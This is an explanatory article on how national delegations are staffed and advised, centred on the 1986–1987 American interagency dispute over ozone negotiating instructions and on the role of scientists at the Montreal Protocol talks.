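# Technical experts in national delegations: ozone, chemical weapons, internet governance, cyber norms and frontier AI

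## How a national delegation is staffed, instructed and advised

A national delegation is the group of people a state formally accredits to speak for it at an international negotiation, or to advise those who speak. On technical subjects, it usually includes diplomats, lawyers, scientists, regulators, military officers and sometimes company employees. The delegation negotiates under written instructions that set out its position, limits and fallbacks, which the ministries at home have agreed among themselves.

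Since the 1980s states have negotiated in this way over chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chemical weapons, the running of the internet and the behaviour of governments in cyberspace. More recently they have begun to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In all these talks governments have needed specialists to explain what they were regulating. It is harder to establish how much the specialists changed the outcome, partly because much of their influence comes before the delegation leaves home.

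### One position, from first draft to ratification

The United States is a convenient example because it publishes its internal rules for making agreements. The central step is Circular 175 authority, the State Department's formal permission to negotiate or sign an international agreement, named after a departmental circular of December 1955. Under the Department of State's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its staff manual, officials may not hold even exploratory talks with another government about a treaty until the Secretary of State, or an officer acting for the Secretary, has agreed in writing.

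An environmental agency that wants a treaty on a pollutant, for example, sends the State Department a draft text, or a detailed summary if no text exists yet, and explains which law authorizes it to make the agreement. It must also disclose any spending outside the approved budget and any major new regulation that the treaty would require. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the State Department tries to answer within 30 days in most cases, and the agency may not start negotiating before then.

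State Department officials turn the request into an action memorandum, a paper that asks a senior officer for a decision. The department's lawyers, its congressional affairs office and any other agency with a substantial interest, such as Defense or Commerce, must clear it first. Clearing a paper means agreeing that it can go forward as worded, so an agency can withhold clearance until a sentence it dislikes is changed. Through this process, called interagency coordination, the parts of one government agree on the instructions. The quality of coordination varies, and in the 1987 ozone talks, the Domestic Policy Council told President Reagan that some agencies had approved the delegation's Circular 175 authority only at staff level.

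Permission to negotiate is not approval of the final text or permission to sign it. The delegation may not present a position that goes beyond its authority, and it needs fresh clearance for a new proposal. For agreements that negotiators conclude in a foreign capital, the U.S. Department of State's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025) are stricter and require negotiators to send any counterproposal home and wait for an answer.

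After a session, the delegation reports back. The UN Environment Programme's *Multilateral Environmental Negotiator's Handbook* (2023) recommends that the report start from the original brief, compare it with what the meeting decided, and record where other countries stood and what remains open. The relevant ministries read the report before the next round and may change the delegation's instructions.

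An American negotiator needs separate written permission from Washington to sign a treaty, even if they already hold "full powers", the document that names the person entitled to sign. According to UNEP's *MEA Negotiator's Handbook* (2007), a state that has signed must not defeat the purpose of the treaty, but in most cases it takes on the specific obligations only by ratifying. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A treaty takes effect only after enough states have joined, seven for the Ramsar convention on wetlands and fifty for the Stockholm convention on persistent pollutants.

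Much of this does not apply to documents that are not intended to be legally binding. American agencies "should" consult the State Department early about a non-binding document, but they do not need the same authority to conclude one. Congress has narrowed the gap by also requiring the department to report significant non-binding documents, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* describes as the first such requirement. The rule does not cover documents that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own powers.

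Poorer and smaller states go through similar stages with far fewer people. The *MEAs negotiators guide* (2021), a general guide to environmental treaties in the online library of SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, covers national needs and the national position first, then the team and its briefing papers. Staffing the meeting itself is harder. At the UN climate talks, many meetings run at once and the small drafting groups work in English without interpreters, according to IIED's *Becoming a UNFCCC delegate* (2026), a guide for newcomers from the least developed countries. A small delegation cannot attend every meeting, so these states rely heavily on negotiating blocs, which agree on common positions beforehand and divide the work.

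### Who does what

Formal rules put few limits on who may join a delegation. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, a state can send five representatives, five alternates and as many advisers, technical advisers and experts as it likes to the General Assembly. Within those limits, each government decides whom to send. American participant lists from 1995, published in the State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996), illustrate these choices well.

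Rafe Pomerance, a deputy assistant secretary of state, led the seventeen-member delegation to the climate talks in New York that February. A head of delegation speaks for the country, or decides who will, and makes trades between issues. The advisers included Susan Biniaz, a State Department lawyer. A delegation's lawyer checks whether the wording does what the government thinks it does and whether the delegation has authority to accept it. Daniel Albritton, who ran an atmospheric research laboratory at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, fits the description of a technical adviser, a member whom the government chooses for knowledge of what is being regulated rather than for diplomatic rank. Most of the others came from agencies with a stake in the result, including Treasury, Energy, Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency, and three were congressional staff members.

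The delegation to a telecommunications standards meeting in Geneva a month earlier was different, with four officials and eleven private-sector advisers from AT&T, IBM, MCI and other companies and industry bodies. For a UN working group on contract law, the government named two law professors as its representative and alternate. A technical adviser from the Environmental Protection Agency led the team at a European meeting on pollution and energy. So specialists sometimes lead a delegation, mostly, it seems, where the agenda is so narrow that a diplomat would have little to trade.

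The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) adopted State Department rules under which every delegate represents the whole government, rather than their own agency, and has to be "indispensable" to the work. Most agencies were to contribute by commenting on the papers in Washington, and companies were to do nearly all of their advising there too, before the delegation left. Specialists who stay in the capital can therefore matter a good deal without appearing on any delegation list. But the 1995 telecommunications delegation hardly fits a policy of leaving companies at home, which suggests how much practice depended on the subject.

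Industry advisers may have divided loyalties, since their employers may gain or lose from the text being negotiated. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978) that private advisers in commodity talks came almost exclusively from industry. Section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974 nonetheless directs the president to seek private-sector views on negotiating objectives before making a trade agreement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2022). A 1982 statute goes further for telecommunications by exempting company representatives from several conflict-of-interest laws when the government designates them to speak for the United States on a particular matter (U.S. Code, 2012).

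Observers, such as environmental groups, industry associations and international organisations, are not part of the delegations. They take part with permission, which a meeting can withdraw. Chairs usually let them speak after the governments and keep them out of the drafting groups. They lobby in the corridors and give friendly delegates suggested wording, which can influence the text when a drafting group is tired and needs a sentence.

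### Four routes into a text

Counting the scientists on a participant list therefore measures only one of the ways in which knowledge reaches a treaty.

Technical experts in the delegation can answer questions on the spot, notice when a definition covers the wrong substance, and discuss technical details with their counterparts from other countries. But they must follow the delegation's instructions, and their issue is negotiated as part of a package. UNEP warns delegates that even the most compelling case on one issue may lose to the need for overall balance.

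Agencies that shape the instructions have earlier and stronger influence because they can refuse to clear a paper. This gives leverage to a regulator's scientists, but also to a ministry that knows little about the subject and fears the cost. The agencies mostly argue in private, and historians can follow the arguments only where a government has released the memoranda.

Tests at home produce knowledge that nobody had when the talks began. The clearest example is a trial inspection, in which a government rehearses a proposed inspection at a real site before negotiators settle the treaty text. If a ministry has insisted that inspectors would see too much or too little, the government can check that claim against the result, and it can also show the result to other states.

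Shared expert panels report to all parties to a treaty rather than to one delegation. In the climate system, the Least Developed Countries Expert Group is one such panel, with limited membership. The larger Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, despite its name, is a meeting of government delegates. A panel can help a country that has no specialists of its own, and a rival government cannot easily dismiss its findings as biased toward one side. It still depends on the parties, who usually decide how it selects members and how often it meets.

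These routes overlap. The same chemist may advise a ministry in March, sit behind the head of delegation in June and write for an expert panel the next year, so it can be impossible to tell which role influenced the outcome.

### Two theories of where a position comes from

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the best-known account of how bargaining at home and abroad fit together, the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table and with their own ministries, legislators and interest groups at another, and a deal must be acceptable at both. Putnam called all the agreements that could win approval at home the "win-set". Two states can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

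In a negotiation over cuts in a pollutant, one government might be able to get any cut from 20 to 50 percent approved at home, and the other any cut up to 30 percent. A deal then has to fall between 20 and 30 percent. If the first country's legislature refuses anything below 28 percent, its negotiator can truthfully say that a smaller cut would not be approved, and the deal has to fall between 28 and 30 percent. If the legislature refuses anything below 35 percent, no deal is possible. A narrow mandate from home is therefore a bargaining advantage unless it is so narrow that it rules out a deal.

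Approval in this theory can be informal, so an agency's clearance of a Circular 175 memorandum counts as a minor form of advance ratification. The theory predicts that international talks will shift when the domestic coalition shifts, and that a technical adviser will matter mainly by changing what a ministry can accept. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival records of the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's account of how leaders behave.

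Putnam's model starts from what the players at home want. The political scientist Peter Haas studied how they come to want it. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. Chemists who agree about a reaction but share no policy aim would not qualify, nor would lobbyists who share an interest but no standards for judging evidence.

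The mechanism begins when officials face a problem they do not understand well enough to tell what their country's interest is. They turn to specialists, who interpret the problem and either identify the national interest themselves or explain enough for officials to work it out. If the specialists also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original crisis. Because members of one network advise several governments, those governments may move toward the same position without being forced to.

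That last point implies that positions should change after specialists gain access, and change most where they have the most access. Haas and his co-authors looked for this pattern by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. Their subjects included whaling, nuclear arms control, food aid and the ozone layer. Haas concluded that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the specialists. He cited a study of the postwar economic settlement in which experts could agree only on matters removed from "the political whirl".

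The theories are compatible, since a government may learn from scientists what it wants and then find that its finance ministry won't pay for it. But a change in who holds a veto at home would be evidence for Putnam's theory, while a change in what the same officials believe would be evidence for Haas's.

### What counts as success, and what else might explain it

A negotiation can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask separately whether states adopted a text, whether they could carry it out, and whether the states that mattered joined. Judged by adoption alone, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was a success. Governments adopted it in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. But the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew in 2011, and Russia and Japan stayed out of the second round of commitments. That round covered 2013 to 2020, and the amendment containing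 it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, according to IIED.

Technical knowledge ought to help most in judging whether a treaty can be carried out, including whether the definitions fit the substances, whether an inspector could detect cheating, and whether a company could comply without closing. Once the text is done, diplomats have less reason to dwell on this than on any other question. UNEP conceded in 2007 that the fast pace of treaty-making may have obscured the question of whether environmental agreements work.

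Even a clear success may owe little to the experts. A powerful state may have wanted the treaty and had the money or market access to get others to join. The main producers may have found a profitable substitute, so that a ban suited them. A frightening event may have led the public to press ministers to act. Or the timing may have been lucky, with a war ending or a new government taking office when a draft was ready. Each of these factors leaves evidence, and most of the famous negotiations involved more than one.

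A few famous cases cannot settle whether expert advice changes a government's position. Treaties become famous largely because they succeeded or failed spectacularly, and few historians study the dull ones, where advice made no difference. Causation may also run the other way, since governments that already take a problem seriously are the ones that send scientists. The most persuasive evidence is a dated record of a written position, then advice or a trial, then a changed position, all before the foreign bargaining or the public mood had shifted. Such complete records are rare and exist mostly for governments that have opened their archives.

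## The American quarrel over ozone instructions, 1986–1987

In November 1986 the State Department authorized its negotiators to seek a treaty that would end almost all use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of refrigerants, solvents and foaming agents that damage the ozone layer. By June 1987 President Reagan had to decide whether to keep that position. Officials in about a dozen agencies had argued over it in the months between, and enough of their memoranda are now public to follow the argument almost week by week.

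### A mandate to phase out CFCs

Secretary of State George Shultz named Richard Benedick, a career diplomat rather than a scientist, as chief negotiator in the summer of 1986. According to Smith (2010), in *Climate Change Negotiations*, the early appointment gave Benedick ample time to guide the American position through a contentious interagency process, which he also headed. Richard Smith was a senior official in the same State Department bureau, so he may have been sympathetic to Benedick.

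John Negroponte, the head of that bureau, sent the request for Circular 175 authority, dated 28 November, to Under Secretary Allen Wallis, who approved it. Negroponte asked for authority to seek an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals, then scheduled cuts of perhaps 95 percent, sparing only limited uses that had no substitute. He also proposed regular scientific reviews that would allow governments to add or remove chemicals and change the schedule. Benedick (1987) later attached an excerpt from the request to a briefing for his superiors, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

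Much of the substance came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff had just completed a five-volume assessment of the risks. In draft Senate testimony kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House ozone papers, EPA administrator Lee Thomas called his agency "instrumental" in developing the position. Nobody could say what level of emissions was safe, so Thomas had recommended a strategy that left a margin for error and gave companies a strong reason to develop substitutes.

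Negroponte also gave a diplomatic reason for aiming so high. If governments only capped CFCs, developing countries could demand a fair share of the permitted market, but they would have less reason to fight over products that would soon be obsolete.

His legal reason was more pressing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and under the settlement a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on further CFC regulation by May 1987. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold for regulation, so without a treaty the United States would probably adopt rules that foreign competitors would not have to follow. The manufacturers' main lobby had dropped its total opposition to controls two months earlier.

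Some agencies had cleared this mandate only at staff level, so their political heads could treat it as something they had never agreed to. Paul Gigot was a White House Fellow on the staff of the Domestic Policy Council, Reagan's Cabinet committee for domestic affairs. In February 1987 he asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified records, he favoured a freeze and joked that Reagan might find himself allied with Germany's Green Party.

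### The retreat toward 20 percent

By April the doubters had a specific alternative, the European Community's proposal for a cut of only 20 percent. Officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Commerce and Interior departments and the White House policy office wanted the United States to accept it. Negroponte, in *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, asked Wallis to telephone those officials' superiors before an interagency meeting on 21 April, six days before the next round of talks in Geneva. An aide marked the request "done" that day, with the names of other officials written above three of the four Negroponte had suggested.

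According to Wallis's talking points, the State Department accepted that the Domestic Policy Council should review the main elements of the position before the government committed itself. But the review would come after the Geneva round, and until then the delegation needed room to negotiate. The talking points also included a warning that if other governments thought the United States was obstructing the treaty, Congress and the courts would impose controls on American companies alone.

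The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) gave the delegation room to explore any schedule between the European 20 percent cut and the much deeper cuts in the American draft, but not to give final agreement to one. No delegate could support a substantial point outside the paper, or discuss a fallback with outsiders without the head of delegation's approval. Because the delegates came from quarrelling agencies, that rule presumably also helped keep their disagreements from other delegations in Geneva.

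In Geneva, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, gathered a few heads of delegation, including Benedick, to draft a compromise. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, reported that none of them formally accepted the result, which became known as the Chairman's text. It contained a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, a 20 percent cut two years after that, and a further 30 percent cut with two possible triggers. The further cut would happen either after six years if a majority of the parties voted for it, or after eight years unless two thirds voted to stop it.

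The choice of trigger could decide whether a further cut took place. Suppose 14 of the treaty's 30 parties wanted the cut and 16 did not. The cut would fail if it required a majority in favour, but an automatic cut would go ahead because its opponents would be four votes short of the 20 needed to stop it.

An EPA panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists had concluded that the lack of a market, rather than any technical barrier, was holding back the more expensive substitutes. Thomas argued that an automatic cut with a slightly longer deadline would give industry both the certainty and the time to develop them.

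### The Cabinet takes up the question

OMB, Interior and other agencies asked for a Cabinet decision after the Geneva talks. The matter went to the Domestic Policy Council, under Attorney General Edwin Meese, because any treaty would require new domestic regulations. The council would therefore decide what American diplomats could seek abroad, at a time when the State Department thought agreement was within reach.

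When the council met on 20 May, Benedick presented the issue alongside a Justice Department lawyer and Robert Watson, who managed upper-atmosphere research at NASA. The heads of NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also attended, as did Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The meeting papers are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987).

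OMB had prepared the background facts, which emphasized what scientists did not know. Its staff pointed out that measurements of ozone in the upper stratosphere differed from the models by as much as 30 to 50 percent. Ground stations showed no trend, while satellites showed a decline that might have causes other than CFCs. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), another White House office, wrote in a memo circulated the same day that it was "quite late for a reversal" of a position that agencies had worked out together.

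The meeting settled nothing. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition, with support from OSTP. Interior officials questioned the science and the cost. They also argued that, in fairness, Europe and Japan should ban most CFC aerosols, as the United States had in 1978, before anyone scheduled further cuts. In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, Negroponte (1987) replied that Washington had already tried this four years earlier. Other governments had refused because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans, and because most of the long-lived CFCs already in the air came from American production.

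Negroponte told Shultz on 29 May that the council's process was "not functioning well" and urged him to write to Meese. Shultz wrote on 1 June, conceding that scientific certainty was probably unattainable. He thought the American position prudent, however, and warned that reversing it would embarrass the country. He and American ambassadors had been pressing foreign governments to accept it, and some had moved toward it. Shultz proposed telling the delegation to continue under its existing authority. If council members had compelling objections, he wanted to take the dispute to the president without delay.

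Meese (1987) answered the next day and declined to hand the matter back. Council members had asked about the scientific facts, the effects on health, and the costs and benefits, and he wanted a "thorough airing" of all their views. But he promised to put the issue before Reagan immediately after another meeting on 11 June, and he noted that Thomas had joined the council. Within weeks, Shultz got his second choice, a presidential decision, instead of the free hand he had proposed.

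### The economists' calculation

The study of costs and benefits came from the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, who generally disliked regulation. On 15 May one of its three members, Thomas Moore, sent the Domestic Policy Council's staff a paragraph for the background paper.

Moore began with the EPA's risk assessment, which estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. The further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700. He applied standard values for a statistical life and discounted benefits far in the future. The 78,700 lives came to $106 billion in 1987 dollars, or about $1.3 million each. At that rate, the 992,900 lives were worth about $1.3 trillion. He put the cost of the freeze and the first cut at no more than $13 billion, so the benefits were roughly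 100 times the costs.

Moore assumed that the models of ozone loss and the EPA's estimates of harm were right, and that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun. The economists' talking points for the 20 May meeting added that they had allowed for no breakthrough in cancer treatment, and that forecasts of CFC growth, especially in poorer countries, were uncertain. On the other hand, Moore had understated the benefits of protecting ozone by leaving out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and crop damage.

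The estimate of deaths prevented depended heavily on the assumptions. In draft Senate testimony dated 8 May, an EPA official had estimated that a global freeze alone would prevent 1.8 million American deaths, nearly twice Moore's figure for a freeze plus a 20 percent cut. But even if the EPA had overstated the deaths tenfold, the benefits would still have been ten times the costs.

The calculation affected sceptics largely because Hodel's side had relied on doubts about the science, and Moore's result held even for someone who shared many of them. Moore had also used the higher of the EPA's cost estimates, so opponents could not easily accuse him of hiding the cost to industry. Some opponents suggested that people could simply protect themselves from the sun. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* describes a cartoon from that June that mocked Hodel for reportedly preferring hats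 and sunglasses to a treaty. The economists replied that people would pay a lot to go outdoors without extensive protection.

Who presented the numbers mattered as much as the numbers themselves, because an EPA official could not have argued as a former skeptic. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes for the 18 June meeting with Reagan, the economists admitted they had been "initially skeptical" and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. They said they had changed their minds only after examining the best available data.

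Benedick later wrote that the analysis "dismayed the revisionists" and swayed officials who had been watching from the sidelines. Stephen DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) also gave economic arguments a significant role, though he was a senior staff economist at the council in 1986–87 and may have been inclined to think so.

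The 100-to-1 ratio, however, applied to the least disputed step. Even the doubters had accepted 20 percent in April, and nobody in the Cabinet opposed a freeze. Moore wrote only that the disputed further cut of 30 percent appeared justified on current knowledge, with a much smaller ratio, and would follow another review. When OMB staff adapted his paragraph for the fact sheet, they kept the deaths and costs but left out the ratio and his favourable view of the further cut.

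### The options memorandum

Benedick drafted his own list of options for the council on 3 June. The State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* offered two choices for the first cut, making it automatic or making it depend on a vote. The Domestic Policy Council's final memorandum to Reagan, issued under the name of its executive secretary, Ralph Bledsoe, included a third, scheduling no cut at all.

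The final version put ten issues to the president. The council was unanimous on five of them, including the freeze, a grace period for developing countries and the eventual aim of eliminating realistic threats to the ozone layer. The agencies differed over how many countries had to join before the treaty took effect, and over whether to demand credit for the 1978 aerosol ban. Interior, CEQ and OSTP wanted the credit, but the State Department warned that asking for it would stall the talks.

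Their positions on the two cuts were as follows.

| Option put to Reagan | 20% cut, about four years after entry into force | Further 30% cut, about eight years after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two thirds of the parties vote to reverse it | State, EPA, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, CEQ, US Trade Representative; also Commerce and Defense, except for CFC 113 | State, EPA |
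| Only if a majority of the parties votes for it after a scientific review | Interior | Justice, Energy, Defense, Health and Human Services, CEQ, US Trade Representative |
| Not scheduled for now | OSTP | Commerce, Interior, OSTP |
| Reagan's choice | Automatic | Automatic |

Nine of the eleven agencies supported the automatic trigger for the first cut, though Commerce and Defense made an exception for CFC 113, a solvent with military uses for which no substitute was available. Only State and EPA supported it for the second cut. Six of the other nine preferred a majority vote, which the Chairman's text also offered. Europe and Japan preferred the vote too, so choosing that option would have given up the American delegation's main demand before the next round.

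The isolation may have surprised the State Department. On 9 June Benedick had told his superiors that Justice, the US Trade Representative and possibly Defense were leaning toward the State and EPA position, but all three supported the majority vote in the end. He also listed the Council of Economic Advisers as a possible doubter on the further cut, more than three weeks after Moore had endorsed it. Neither the council nor OMB appears in the final line-up. Whatever effect the calculation had on other officials, it did not win any other agency's support for the automatic 30 percent cut.

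Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled the State and EPA option on every question where the agencies disagreed.

The next day the White House (1987) issued the decisions as instructions in Reagan's name. The delegation was to seek the freeze, both automatic cuts, strong reporting and enforcement rules, and trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. It did not have to seek credit for the aerosol ban. El Jawhari, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members, 06/25/1987*, praised the clear orders but criticized the lack of a rationale. That omission mattered less to the negotiators, who already knew the arguments and needed to know how far they could go.

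Reagan had chosen to let the delegation judge when enough countries had joined, as the State Department wanted, but the losing side won one concession. The instructions included an added line saying he expected the number to be "well above a majority" of the major producers and consumers. White House staff then prepared his chief of staff, Howard Baker, to press the same point on Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead, and to ask him to keep the negotiating reports classified because they wanted no leaks about the split.

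### Scientists on both sides

The office most directly responsible for scientific advice to the president, OSTP, opposed scheduling either cut, so this was not simply a victory of scientists over politicians. OSTP had some grounds for its position. The cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica was still in dispute, and a major re-evaluation of the satellite and ground data was due later that year. Graham's office wanted to wait for better evidence, while Thomas thought the chemicals lasted so long in the atmosphere that waiting was itself a risk. The two sides disagreed about what to do under uncertainty, which atmospheric chemistry alone could not settle.

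An agency's scientists did not determine its vote either. Shultz credited NASA and NOAA research with producing much of the international consensus on the threat. NASA does not appear in the line-up of agencies, and NOAA belonged to the Commerce Department, which opposed scheduling the second cut.

Control over the drafting explains more. State and EPA had written the November mandate, and Benedick had taken a text based on it into three negotiating rounds. By the time the Cabinet examined the matter, the Chairman's text already had the American structure, and any agency that wanted a weaker agreement had to argue for retreating from it. OSTP and Interior could therefore be made to look like the ones changing a policy that their heads may never have approved.

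But the drafting advantage had limits, because the Cabinet reopened the mandate during the talks. West Germany and Japan, which had reconsidered their positions under American pressure, began to ask whether Washington was changing its mind. After May, the council's staff and OMB were writing the papers that ministers read, and State's arguments became one set among many. If each agency had had one vote, the automatic second cut would have lost nine to two.

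### Other explanations for Reagan's choice

No released record shows what persuaded Reagan between 18 and 24 June. Benedick thought Shultz's personal interventions were decisive, and the documents partly support him. Shultz's letter helped to secure a presidential decision, and on the evening of the 18th Whitehead sent Baker a summary of State's choices on each question. Reagan initialled the same ones. But Benedick was hardly neutral about his own department, and the match does not show that Reagan followed the advice because it came from Shultz.

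The National Security Archive also points to the Iran-Contra hearings, the congressional inquiry into secret arms sales to Iran, which had weakened both Reagan and the conservatives around him. No ozone memorandum directly supports this explanation. In June most agencies were still willing to oppose the State Department on the second cut, so the conservatives could still fight, though they may have been too weak to continue after losing.

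Reagan had also had skin cancers removed. Shultz suggested to documentary makers that this helped the president understand the issue, while Thomas told TIME that Reagan became more supportive once it was clear there was business support and a market for alternatives. Both recollections date from long after the event.

The evidence is strongest for pressure from Congress and the courts, because officials wrote about it before the decision and at every stage of the dispute. In May the EPA joined the Natural Resources Defense Council in asking the court for more time, partly to keep a domestic proposal from unsettling the talks. The new deadline for a proposal was 1 December, so the threat remained. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent, and the two cuts totalled 50 percent. Bills for cuts of up to 95 percent were on hold while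 the negotiations made progress.

In Putnam's terms, pressure at the domestic table pushed the negotiators toward a stronger treaty, because a weak one risked leading to the unilateral rules that Commerce and Interior feared most. All eleven agencies faced this pressure, yet nine still preferred something less than an automatic second cut, including Justice, whose lawyers knew the litigation. The law made some treaty very attractive to everyone but left open how strong it would be.

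The technical work did much to create that legal pressure. On 4 June David Colson, a State Department lawyer, gave Negroponte his office's judgment that the courts would not uphold an EPA decision not to regulate, because officials had already said on the record that continued use of CFCs at present levels carried a large risk of ozone depletion (Wampler 2015, *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*).

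## Scientists and companies in the ozone talks, 1985–2026

On 16 September 1987, less than three months after Reagan issued his instructions, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then to cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Both cuts were automatic, as the American delegation had wanted. Developing countries could delay the whole schedule for ten years.

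The quarrel in Washington cannot explain why the other governments accepted this. Some scholars credit atmospheric scientists, and others credit chemical companies that had new products to sell. Scientists and company representatives were both in Montreal, though mostly outside the delegations.

### The September 1987 participant list

UNEP's *Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons to the Vienna Convention* (1987) is a list of expected participants dated 4 September, ten days before the conference opened. The counts below group people by employer, not training. They count everyone named under a country heading once, even if the country entered them for both the preliminary session and the conference.

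Staff of embassies, consulates and UN missions count as foreign ministry. Environment ministers, their aides and pollution regulators count as environment ministry. Weather services and research institutes count as scientific services even if they belong to an environment ministry, as Canada's did. Anyone whose employer is missing, or fits none of the groups, goes into the last row. The counts leave out observers, unnamed ambassadors and thirteen countries that UNEP marked "waitlist", apparently because they were waiting for travel money. The remaining 120 people came from 43 countries.

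| Employer | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry or regulator | 57 | All five Norwegians; ten of Canada's twelve |
| Foreign ministry or diplomatic post | 38 | Six of Japan's eleven; Benedick |
| Trade, industry or economic ministry | 6 | Four of Japan's eleven; one of Britain's seven |
| Scientific service | 5 | One each from Canada, Chile, Italy, New Zealand and the Soviet Union |
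| Company or industry association | 3 | One each from Austria, France and Venezuela |
| Other or unclear | 11 | All four Swiss; a member of a Thai law faculty |

New Zealand's scientist was T. S. Clarkson, an atmospheric chemist at its meteorological service, who was due to travel with the associate environment minister. France listed Maurice Verhille of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer, as an adviser to its delegation. Japan's list began with the head of the chemical products division at the trade ministry, which had four people on the list against one from the Environment Agency. Judging by those numbers, the trade ministry appears to have had the larger stake, though the order of names does not prove who led.

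Canada's observers included a vice president of DuPont's Canadian subsidiary, the executive director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and two members of parliament.

Even if all eleven unclear cases were scientists, the scientific services would have only 16 people. Coding by employer understates technical knowledge, since a Norwegian senior engineer and the head of Canada's chemicals control division both count as environment officials. But 21 of the 43 countries listed a single person, usually a diplomat or an environment official, who would have had no colleague to consult on chemistry.

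The list shows planned rather than actual attendance. It names only Benedick for the United States, with a note that there was no official confirmation, and has no entry for West Germany, which signed the protocol. The counts therefore leave out nearly everyone from two of the largest CFC-producing countries, and they cannot show which American agencies or companies had people in the delegation.

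Nine of the observers came from industry, seven of them from American companies or trade associations, including DuPont, General Motors and the manufacturers' main lobby. Six came from environmental and legal organisations, including two from the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawsuit had helped to force the US government to address the issue.

### Assessments, models and weights

Because the delegations included so few scientists, negotiators at Montreal got their science mainly from earlier joint work by researchers from several countries. The most important was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume assessment that the World Meteorological Organization published in 1986 with NASA and other agencies. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. Earlier assessments had come from separate American, British and European bodies, so a government could choose the forecast it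 liked. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* estimated that continued emissions of the two main CFCs at 1980 rates would eventually thin the ozone layer by about 9 percent on average.

Such forecasts came from computer models of the upper atmosphere. According to the notes to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by sunlight take place there, and most models included no more than about 150 of them. Modellers typically ran the models forward a hundred years, so the results depended heavily on the assumed growth in CFC emissions. Emissions growing at 2.5 percent a year rise nearly twelvefold in a century, compared with a little more than threefold at 1.2 percent. The projected harm to health was 90 percent greater in the faster case. Two groups could therefore agree on all the chemistry and still disagree widely about the danger because they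 expected the market for refrigerators and foam to grow at different rates.

UNEP tried to remove this source of confusion in April 1987 by bringing modellers from several countries to Würzburg, in West Germany, to compare their models' predictions for the same control strategies. Any remaining differences had to come from the models themselves. The results were close enough for Tolba to tell delegates in Geneva later that month that scientific disagreement no longer excused inaction. No delegation could dismiss the comparison as an American calculation, since other countries' modellers had taken part.

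Scientists also gave the negotiators a common measure for comparing chemicals, called ozone-depleting potential. It is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of a chemical destroys over its lifetime in the air, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. The protocol gave a weight of 1.0 to CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 to CFC-113 and 0.6 to CFC-115. Governments then limited the weighted total of the five CFCs instead of setting a schedule for each.

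Suppose that in 1986 a country used 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-12, mostly in foams and refrigerators, and 50 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113. Its weighted total was (100 × 1.0) + (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8), or 240 tonnes. A 20 percent cut would lower its ceiling to 192 tonnes, and a 50 percent cut to 120. If its electronics factories still needed that much solvent, the country could keep all 50 tonnes, which would count as 40 of the 120. That would leave 80 tonnes for the other two chemicals, a cut of 60 percent.

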